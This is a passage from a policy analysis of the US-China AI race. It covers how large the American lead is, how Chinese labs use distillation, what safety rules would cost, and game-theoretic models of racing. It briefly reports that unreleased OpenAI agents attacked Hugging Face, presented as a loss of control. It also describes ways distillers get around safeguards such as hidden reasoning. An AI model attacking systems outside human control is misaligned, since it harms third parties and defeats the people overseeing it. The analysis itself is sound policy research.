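A lead in warheads, however, is an imperfect stand-in for a lead in AI. After 1949 both superpowers knew how to build the bomb, and superiority meant having more bombs. Only four of the more than 80 years in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data are years when just one country had the technology.

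### Whether use matters more than invention

Rosenberg's figures on unassembled bombs suggest that the country that gains from a new technology may be the one that puts it to use, whoever invents it. Jeffrey Ding makes this argument about economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), and Michael Horowitz makes it about armed forces in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010).

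Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which almost every industry can use. He argues that countries rise by spreading these technologies through the whole economy, which takes decades and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and became the strongest economy. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because the United States trained more people in computing and used computers more widely.

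If AI works the same way, how a country's models rank matters less than how widely it adopts AI, and the United States ranks 21st in adoption. But Ding's theory explains economic growth over decades and is based on only a few cases. It may be of little use for judging who can stop a cyberattack next year, even if it correctly predicts which country will be richest in 2050.

Horowitz argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much armed forces must reorganise to use it. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flat deck in 1918 and had a clear lead. Between the wars, though, the Royal Navy mostly used carriers to support its battleships, and for most of that time the air force controlled the planes. Japan and the United States learned to use carriers as their main striking force. In December 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers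 operating together, which Britain had never organised its navy to do.

A follower can copy a ship more easily than years of training and a changed career structure, so Horowitz expects an advantage to last longer when it requires extensive reorganisation. This suggests that a country whose armed forces learned to use AI well might stay ahead for longer than one that only had the best model, because rivals cannot use distillation to copy a well-trained staff.

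The capacity to adopt is therefore a third factor, and it competes with both of the others as an explanation of who is safe. Project Glasswing makes the point with numbers. If defenders can patch *c* flaws a month and the head start lasts *m* months, the number they fix in time is

*F* = min(*N*, *c* × *m*),

where *N* is the number of flaws they know about. For the open-source projects, *c* was about 99 and *N* was in the thousands. Over a seven-month head start that gives an *F* of 693. An eighth month would add 99 fixes, while doubling the number of people able to write and check patches would add 693. A better model, which mainly raises *N*, would add none, unless it could also write patches that maintainers trusted. Stricter safeguards on the model would not raise *c* either, though they might lengthen *m* by keeping the model away from attackers.

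Adoption partly overlaps with governance. A law requiring hospitals to install patches quickly would both regulate risk and speed up repairs. But adoption and governance can also conflict. Faster adoption increases a country's exposure to bad AI systems as well as its gains from good ones. The Patriot crews of 2003 had adopted an advanced system without enough training in its errors, and Hegseth's strategy tries to speed up adoption by removing tests.

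Few countries in history have been secure because they invented something, which weakens the case for putting the technical lead first. The case for putting governance first also has a problem, because good rules would not have helped the Royal Navy understand what carriers were for.

### Whether a lead in AI could become decisive

Those who expect a decisive lead reply that AI differs from aircraft carriers and electricity because no earlier technology could improve itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one. A small lead might then grow until followers could not close it.

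Whether this happens depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of chips and AI systems do all its research. Let *s* be the number of times its software doubles in efficiency whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Each further doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*s*) times as much research as the one before. But the research also goes twice as fast, because the software doing it has become twice as efficient. Compared with the previous doubling, each one therefore takes

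2^(1/*s*) ÷ 2

times as long. If *s* is above 1, progress accelerates, and if *s* is below 1, it slows down.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months, so that a six-month lead is worth one doubling. If *s* is 2, the fifth doubling takes only a month and a half, and the same lead is then worth at least four doublings. If *s* is 0.8, the fifth takes a year, and the lead is worth only half a doubling. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), think *s* is more likely than not above 1, but they stress how uncertain the estimates are. The value would probably fall over time as developers used up the easier ideas.

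The calculation assumes that AI does everything, and this is where the limits appear. Researchers have to run experiments on a limited supply of chips, and a large training run may take months however clever its designers are. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the research process enormously and leaves the rest as slow as before, the whole process cannot go faster than

*r* = 1 / (1 − *f*)

times its old speed. For research to run 10 times as fast, the pace behind Aschenbrenner's century of progress in a decade, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work. For the 40-fold pace at which a six-month lead would match the Gulf War gap, the share would have to be 97.5%.

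The available measurement is far lower. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which corresponds very roughly to an *r* of 2. At that rate, a six-month lead equals one year of ordinary progress, which could matter in a cyber conflict but would not overturn the military balance. The estimate covers only one company and one kind of task, and the speed may keep rising. A decisive lead is therefore possible, but nobody has yet shown that one is near, and the argument for it rests more on theoretical models than on evidence from past leads.

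### Whether rivals would let it happen

Even if research did compound, rivals might try to stop the leader before it became dominant. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the rival nearing dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang had told Trump weeks earlier that America must win the AI war. The paper calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

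A rival could begin with spying and then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs. If that failed, it could attack a data centre's power supply or bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers can already threaten each other in this way, because data centres are large, easy to find and hard to defend. To make the standoff safer, they propose that states build data centres away from cities and make clear in advance which projects would provoke an attack and how far the attack might escalate. States could still compete in chips and ordinary uses of AI, but none could safely race to build superintelligence.

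This claim is narrower than Katzke and Futerman's argument that a decisive lead defeats itself, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Deterrence by sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence, because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but must sabotage an AI project before it succeeds, which requires recognising the danger in time. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its owner has learned to do with the chips inside. If *s* were well above 1, the warning might last only weeks. A nervous government could also mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance and attack it. And sabotage mostly delays a project, because the developer can repair the machines and restore a copy of its model.

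Past nuclear programmes offer mixed support. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the bombing pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons effort. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964 but decided against it, and it never seriously tried to stop the Soviet programme by force. In all these cases, the stronger side attacked or considered attacking a weaker country's project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the reverse, with a follower sabotaging a leader that has nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was the follower from 1945 to 1949, and it stole the design and built its own bomb. It had no practical way to wreck Los Alamos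 from a distance, whereas China could try to disrupt an American data centre with a cyberattack and deny it afterwards.

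## How large the American lead is and how much of it governance would cost

The Soviet Union copied the American bomb, and Chinese AI companies have stayed close to American ones partly by copying them. How much of its lead the United States would lose by governing AI depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are and how much they rely on American work, because companies that rely on that work may slow down when American companies do.

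### Measurements of the gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Mahmood cited this analysis in testimony to Congress. Epoch compares models on an index that combines many tests. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's capability, so success on a hard test counts for more. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months on cyber tasks. That range covers only one skill, so it is more useful for predicting when criminals will get a dangerous tool than for comparing two countries.

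A strong new model can make the gap look very different. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which it says beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) measured the gap on Epoch's index and on a popular index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| | Epoch's index | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
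| Time since American models scored about the same as Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Gap between the two countries' trend lines | 6.1 months | 2.9 months |
| When China overtakes if the trends continue | Never | Late 2027 |

The indices disagree because they emphasize different skills. The Artificial Analysis index gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 was strong. In early results on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model that was already seven months old.

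Both measurements look back to the date when American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now, but a government preparing its defences needs to know how long China will take to match the best American model. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic gave it to selected partners, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. The backward-looking gap was only about five months because it leaves out Mythos Preview, which Kimi K3 was far from matching.

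Most other estimates are between three and nine months. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* gives six to eight months, and David Sacks has said six to nine. The 2.7% lead that Stanford HAI reported comes from the Arena leaderboard, where the lead was 17% in 2023, according to War on the Rocks.

The gap may have widened since the summer. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that it could grow to nine months. The best American model then scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in ways that hurt Chinese models, so part of the change since July comes from the new method.

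### How release dates hide part of the lead

These estimates mostly use release dates, but developers may finish a model much earlier. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Partners got it six weeks later, and the public waited about three and a half months for Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability. Chinese developers seem to release their models sooner after finishing them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, therefore adds two months to the American lead, raising Epoch's figure from seven months to about nine.

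The two months are a personal estimate that outsiders cannot check. The direction of the error is fairly clear, though, and it affects the debate about governance. A company that tests a model longer before release looks less far ahead than one that rushes, even if both finished building their models on the same day.

Test scores also don't measure how much computation a model needs. If two models are equally capable but one needs half as many chips, the same number of chips can run twice as many copies of it. scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 needs more computation than American models to reason through the same problem, which would make the practical American lead larger than it appears from the scores.

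### How Chinese developers keep up

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that, for someone who wants to slow American development, today's gap matters less than how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from domestic chips, talent and data and a part that comes from the United States.

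The most detailed estimate of these parts is IFP's, as reported by ChinaTalk. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this should put the United States about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation lets China make up about 6.5 of those months, which leaves an American lead of about 6.5 months, close to the gap that Epoch measured.

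In its August 2026 report, IFP used a compute advantage of about 10 times and a lead of about eight months, and cited an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add seven more months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. These estimates agree well, but the evidence on distillation is thin, and they may share much of it.

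Distillation saves so much because American companies now spend more than half their compute on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways to solve a problem and learns from those that work. In early 2024 the share was about 5%. A company that copies the successful answers can skip much of this search. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

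Chinese companies' use of American models has grown quickly. Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, about 13 million came from MiniMax and focused on coding by agents. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese companies, mostly Alibaba. Toner (2026) told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic regarded such campaigns as breaches of their terms of service.

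Chinese developers and officials dispute much of this. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in its design. Chinese officials told the Commerce Department in July that distillation is a standard technique, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They have a point about the technique, since American developers also distil their own models to make smaller ones (CNAS, 2026). Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, cited in the Straits Times article, found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use.

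IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China does, but have access to only about 10 times as much as China has. It attributes the difference to approved chip sales, smuggling, foundries that may be making chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud services that let Chinese companies legally rent the best American chips. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand, accessed through the cloud.

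Model theft and shared ideas are harder to measure. IFP says American companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their model weights. Methods spread through gossip, staff who change jobs and researchers who reconstruct a result from public information. For example, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that within seven months a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. ChinaTalk adds that the specialised data and practice tasks that frontier developers buy at a premium often go on wider sale months later for much less. It therefore thinks fast-following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months to China.

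Chinese companies might instead be close because they use compute more efficiently. They have discovered important ways to do this, but those discoveries spread to American companies too. ChinaTalk also doubts that laboratories with less compute would find such improvements faster, since they can run fewer experiments.

### The new defences

American developers have started to close these routes. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers collecting answers for training. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses as distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. Hindustan Times reports that they might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

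Neither company has measured how much the new measures have hurt Chinese models. A 99% cut to 180 million messages would still leave 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. A frontier model needs far more data than the small model in that experiment, but distillers can choose which answers to keep. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures.

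ChinaTalk describes several ways that foreign developers can train on the outputs of American models despite safeguards. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also reports that foreign developers buy logs of legitimate users' conversations with American models. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding a model's reasoning is especially weak protection for coding, because an agent has to show which files it edits and which commands it runs, and a developer can test whether the code works.

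Still, the defences seem to be causing delays. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to a source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to rented overseas computing power entirely.

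These reports come from unnamed people, and a model may be late for many reasons. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says its new design matches models about three to four times the size. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to slow updates to existing models first and the compute rule to do more damage to new flagships, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese developers can sustain long training runs on domestic systems.

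### What a doubling of compute is worth

IFP's estimate allows a rough calculation of what a slowdown would cost. Suppose each doubling of the American compute advantage adds the same number of months to the lead. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so 13 months of lead works out at 3.25 months per doubling. If *C* is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, the lead before any copying is

*L* = 3.25 × log₂ *C*.

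Halving American compute would reduce *C* from 16 to 8 and shorten this lead, *L*, by a quarter, from 13 months to 9.75.

But copying has already reduced the 13 months to 6.5. If distillation still closed 6.5 months of the gap after the cut, the remaining lead would be 3.25 months. If it closed half of the gap instead, about 4.9 months would remain. The second case may be more realistic, because a smaller lead leaves less to copy. Either way, the loss is at most 3.25 months, or half of the current lead.

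The assumption of 3.25 months per doubling could be wrong. In its August report, IFP expected that raising the advantage from about 10-fold to well over 100-fold would add "several months" to the lead, whereas the formula gives at least 11. If each further doubling adds less to the lead than the one before, the first halving of the advantage might shorten the lead by less than 3.25 months, and later halvings by more.

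National totals can also mislead, because frontier progress depends on how much compute one developer can put into one model. The formula gives a lead of 7.5 months for a five-fold American advantage. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecast only three to six months, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. If China gathered its chips in one laboratory while the United States kept dividing its own, the lead could shrink even if the totals stayed the same.

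A lasting limit would also reduce the lead more than a single cut. Suppose, hypothetically, that American compute stayed frozen while China's doubled every year. The lead from compute would fall by 3.25 months each year and disappear after four years. Anthropic adds that more compute lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms. A developer that lost half its chips would therefore fall further behind over time than the formula implies.

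### What ordinary safety rules would cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of regulation comes from Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten in November 2025. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These mostly require large developers to publish their safety policies and the rules their models should follow, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

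By his estimate, METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, together spend perhaps $20 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, which is about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more that training the next generation of models might cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer 1%. He expected the next demands to be safety audits by outsiders and ways to check where chips are, and he added perhaps another 1% for these.

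By Alexander's numbers, an American developer that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large after a 2% rise in costs. By the formula above, that rise shortens the lead by about three days. Alexander thought a 10-fold advantage was worth one to two years, which would make the loss three to six days. He worried more about rules for businesses that use AI, such as a Colorado law that requires yearly assessments for discrimination, because he expects China to compete hardest on applying AI.

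Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but thought he had measured the wrong effect of safety rules. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Krishnan argues that a company cannot separate safety work from everything else it does. Each extra approval slows the people waiting for it. Facebook's legal department makes up about 2.5% of its staff, but he believes it slows the business by much more. He adds that rules tend to grow after lawmakers create an agency to enforce them, and that strong researchers may avoid companies with heavy compliance work.

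Krishnan makes a good point about delay, because a test that costs $25 million might also hold up a $25 billion model for a month. But he does not measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and the informal estimate of 1% already includes some delay. California had already passed its law when Alexander wrote, and the American lead does not seem to have shrunk since. However, a year of experience with one fairly mild law cannot show what stricter rules would do.

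Alexander conceded that such costs might tip a close race if he was wrong by a factor of ten and there were ten of them. If ten rules each added 10%, training would cost about 2.6 times as much, and the formula gives a loss of about 4.5 months. That is most of a 6.5-month lead, even though no single rule would shorten the lead by more than two weeks.

### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk's analysis, published in December 2026, examines how two stronger American policies would affect Chinese AI. One would limit how much compute companies use for development or how far they let AI automate their research. The other would let companies develop at full speed but make them wait longer before releasing each new model, so that they could test it.

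It concludes that limits on inputs would use up a substantial part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because a large cut in compute would delay American progress by fewer months than people expect, China is short of chips, and Chinese developers would have fewer American advances to copy. mtslive's *America First* makes a similar case for slowing down without a treaty, but mtslive calls the idea speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each Chinese model depends on American ones.

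Delaying a release by several months might not shorten the American lead, because Chinese developers cannot distil a model until they can use it. Suppose, using ChinaTalk's rough figures, that they need seven months after an American release to match a model, or 14 months after the Americans finish it if they have nothing to copy. They would then match the model on whichever date came first.

| Months the American developer holds the model | Months from its completion until China matches it | Months from its release until China matches it |
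|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 6 | 13 | 7 |
| 9 | 14 | 5 |
| 12 | 14 | 2 |

If the American release is delayed by up to seven months, the publicly visible gap stays the same, while the gap between what the two countries can build grows. Delaying longer only brings the American release closer to the date when China would reach the same capability alone. In practice the change would be more gradual, because Chinese developers copy some things and discover others. They can also use stolen weights and leaked methods before a release, so the gap would grow less than the table shows if those routes mattered more than distillation.

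The calculation also assumes that all leading American developers wait, since Chinese companies could otherwise copy whichever one released first. The American developers would lose revenue during the delay. ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors, but the developers would still have less money for chips and research.

Delaying a model's release does little to protect against loss of control. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased models, so a rule about public release would not have stopped them. IFP also fears that a widening gap between what a company uses internally and what the public can buy would concentrate power in that company. Delay is more useful against misuse if defenders get early access to the model, as they did under Project Glasswing.

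Both policies rely on China continuing to need American models, and the new defences may weaken that dependence. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder reportedly bans his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thinks copying can help a company catch up but makes it hard to overtake. If other Chinese companies stop distilling, by choice or because American safeguards prevent it, their models might fall further behind at first and then improve at a pace that depends much less on the United States. If the United States then slowed down, it would start with a larger lead but lose it faster.

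### When slowing down would cost more

Pacing would shorten the lead much more than Alexander's safety bills would. By the formula, a six-week delay like Anthropic's takes as much off the lead as a 34% rise in training costs. Under Amodei's proposed legal speed limit, a developer that finished two much more capable models a year would spend four to six months waiting before it could use them to build their successors. It could keep working with older models while it waited, so it would lose less time than that. But if it lost even half of those four to six months each year and China kept up its pace, a lead of seven to nine months would run out in roughly two to four and a half years.

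A decade-long slowdown, as in Plan A, would last far longer than any estimate of the American lead. So China would have to slow down too, either because it agreed to or because it could not advance alone.

Policymakers also don't agree on how much of the lead they need to keep. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, researcher Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None gave a clear answer, and she concludes from their policies that they want the largest lead possible. Sacks has said that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If he is right, losing even three days of the lead is a reason to object to a rule, though a very small one.

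Each month would matter more if AI were speeding up its own development. At 10 times the ordinary pace of research, the three-day delay from Alexander's safety rules would equal about a month of ordinary progress, and a six-week delay would equal more than a year. This is Krishnan's best argument against treating small delays as harmless. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests a pace about twice that of a year earlier, so a three-day delay would equal only about six days at the earlier pace. IFP notes that Epoch's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, so the progress lost to ordinary safety rules still looks small. That loss could grow quickly, and a law based on today's numbers would need a way to adjust.

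### Rules that protect the lead

Some rules slow the leader, while others make it harder for rivals to catch up. SB 53 does a little of both, since it takes some staff time but also requires companies to report how they protect unreleased model weights. Verifying the location of chips would help inspectors enforce a future treaty and make smuggling harder in the meantime. IFP also wants the government to reassure companies that they can share information about distillation without breaking competition law.

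Security can be cheap compared with what it protects. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $277–345 million for a large data centre built to keep out the most capable states, which is a little over 1% of the $25 billion that Alexander expected a training run to cost. Anthropic's defences against distillation also look worthwhile. If they cost 7% of its revenue and it therefore bought 7% less compute, the formula gives a loss of about 10 days, whereas stopping distillation completely would gain up to 6.5 months.

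The formula can also be used to estimate the effects of chip policy. Alexander cites IFP projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If the US government also allowed sales of advanced chips to China, the ratio would fall to about 1.7.

| Change | Effect on the lead before copying |
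|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2% to training costs | −0.1 months |
| Ten rules that each add 10% | −4.5 months |
| Half of American compute given up | −3.25 months |
| Smuggling at its usual rate (31-fold falls to 10-fold) | −5.3 months |
| Smuggling and open chip sales (31-fold falls to 1.7-fold) | −13.6 months |

The last two rows overstate the immediate effect, because the ratios count only chips added in one year and each country also has older ones. The rows still support Alexander's view that chip sales matter far more to the lead than safety rules do. By this measure, open sales alone would shorten the lead by about 8.3 months, roughly 90 times his estimate for the safety rules he considered.

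Krishnan's objection also applies to security, because researchers work more slowly when they need permission to use a model's weights. Other safety measures could help rivals directly. For example, Plan A would make developers publish training methods, which followers could copy. Embedded evaluators would increase the number of people who could leak secrets, so they would need the same security checks as the company's staff.

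## Whether a larger lead makes developers more careful

IFP predicted that a larger American lead would make companies put more computing power into safety, but nobody can test this on real countries. Researchers have instead modeled how self-interested developers would behave in simplified races, paid volunteers to compete in one, and watched people with some knowledge of AI role-play others. In the simplest model, a longer lead always allows more safety. The effect is less clear in later models, mainly because a lead that makes the leader more careful can make the follower more reckless.

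### How much safety a lead allows

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford paper that models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

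A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. The paper calls *e* enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *D*, which is then its own chance of a safe success. If the follower accepts second place, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that at (1 − *e*) × *s*. Cutting corners pays for the follower only if

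*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*) × *s*,

which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore afford safety up to

*s* = *D*/*e*,

or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*. Any more would give the follower a reason to overtake, and any less would add risk for no benefit.

With a lead of 0.3 and an *e* of 1, the leader can set *s* as high as 0.3 without losing the race, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5, the same lead allows an *s* of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. Against a fully hostile rival (an *e* of 1), the leader would need a lead of 0.6 to get the risk that low. Halving enmity lowers the risk as much as doubling the lead, because a follower that minds losing less has less reason to take risks to win.

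*D* is a developer's lead divided by the extra time it would need to make AI completely safe. If that took an extra year, a seven-month lead would give a *D* of about 0.58, and the risk against a fully hostile rival would be 42%. If it took ten extra years, *D* would be about 0.06 and the risk 94%. Halving enmity would remove the risk in the first case but only lower it to 88% in the second. The risk therefore depends much more on how long safety work takes, which Amodei and Lifland dispute, than on whether the American lead is six months or eight.

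The formula also gives the safest result that these payoffs allow. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk, so a follower that expects to lose gives up nothing by abandoning safety. If it has already done so, the leader has to keep *s* below *D* to stay in front, and with a lead of 0.3 the risk is 70% however low the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams that cut safety a little at a time in response to each other. Careful teams that did this would stop at *D*/*e*, but a rival that was careless from the start would force the leader to accept less safety.

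### Easing the rivalry

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a commercial version, in which developers pledge to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. If *t* is the share they pledge, and *d* is how bad the donation seems to them on the same scale as enmity, the pledge reduces enmity to

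*e* × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *t* × *d*).

If fully hostile developers pledged half of the profits and *d* was 0.4, *e* would fall from 1 to 0.625. With a lead of 0.3, this would lower the risk of disaster from 70% to 52%.

The pledge works only if the losers expect the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such powerful AI might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. States would have even less reason to trust one another, because no court could enforce the pledge.

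The model also shows why the effect of chip controls depends partly on how China would react, the question Bauschard raises. If controls doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity (*e*) from 0.4 to 0.8, the risk would stay at 50%. Nobody has measured *e*.

### What rivals know about each other

More information makes this race more dangerous. For two fully hostile teams whose capabilities could differ by up to twice the capability a team gives up for complete safety, the paper's formulas give a zero risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know both. With five teams, the risk under full information is 67%.

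Teams that don't know how they rank against their rivals can't tell whether cutting safety would win them the race, and doing so might spoil a victory they would have had anyway. Once the ranking is public, a leader with a close rival knows it has to cut safety to stay ahead.

The teams in the model learn only about capability. The model's result may therefore seem to count against publishing leaderboards and estimates of the American lead, but it doesn't cover what an embedded evaluator would add, which is evidence of whether a rival was keeping its safety promises. Two developers who could check that might agree to slow down together.

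In later work on international races, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also modeled how information and uncertainty affect the incentive to take risks. A 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh suggests the opposite of Armstrong's. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), hidden capabilities in that model make it harder for two firms to keep up a slower pace. Secrecy may therefore encourage caution while developers act alone but undermine it once they try to cooperate.

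### When the leader pauses and the follower races

Teams in Armstrong's model can choose any level of safety. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) think governments are more likely to face a choice between pausing and racing. In their model, two countries try to build superintelligence. A country that pauses develops it safely if it wins. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control, which is a catastrophe for both countries.

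Let *C* be the cost of that catastrophe compared with the benefit of a safe win, so that a *C* of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. Let *x* be the chance that a country's rival would win if both made the same choice. For a contest in which the winner takes everything and the outcome depends closely on the lead, the paper's formulas reduce to two rules. A country pauses if its rival also pauses when

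*C* ≥ 5.18*x* − 1,

and it pauses even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ 19.7*x* − 1.

A longer lead makes *x* smaller for the leader and larger for the follower, so the leader becomes more willing to pause and the follower less willing. The table shows the results of the two rules for leads of different sizes. Racing against a country that has paused is worth 0.15 on the same scale.

| Lead | Leader's chance if both choose alike | *C* = 1 | *C* = 2 | *C* = 5 |
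|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |
| 0.1 | 73% | Both race | Both race | Both pause |
| 0.2 | 88% | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
| 0.3 | 95% | Leader pauses, follower races | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |

The paper describes four cases. In Preemption, both developers race, and each fears a rival's victory more than a catastrophe. In Trust, both might pause or both might race, and each would pause if it were confident that the other would. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader is sure enough of winning to be careful, but the follower sees the leader's delay as its only chance.

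If *C* is 2, two equal countries could agree to pause. With a lead of 0.1 they can't, because the follower no longer wants to pause and the lead is too small for the leader to pause alone. At a lead of 0.2, the leader is careful again, but the follower still doesn't want to pause. If *C* is 5, a lead of any size helps, because both countries then prefer to pause anyway, while equal countries would have to trust each other to do it. Whether a larger lead makes a joint pause easier therefore depends on how much the follower fears losing control.

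Subversion is still safer than both sides racing. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 62% of the time after it pauses, and the follower wins the other 38%. Of the follower's wins, 15% end in catastrophe, so the overall risk is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. But pausing also raises the leader's chance of losing from 12% to 38%. A government that expected the winner to dominate it might refuse to pause, and Trump and Bessent fear such a loss from an American slowdown.

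Reducing the winner's gains changes the follower's choice when a longer lead can't. At a lead of 0.2 and a *C* of 2, the follower would also pause if winning brought only 60% of the advantage it brings in a winner-takes-all contest. Roussel and colleagues note that this agrees with Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models.

The model assumes that the follower can race at full speed whatever the leader does, which leaves out China's reliance on American AI models. Subversion may therefore be less likely than the table suggests. The model also assumes that a pause makes AI completely safe. This makes Subversion look less likely, because a leader that expected to learn little from pausing would have less reason to pause.

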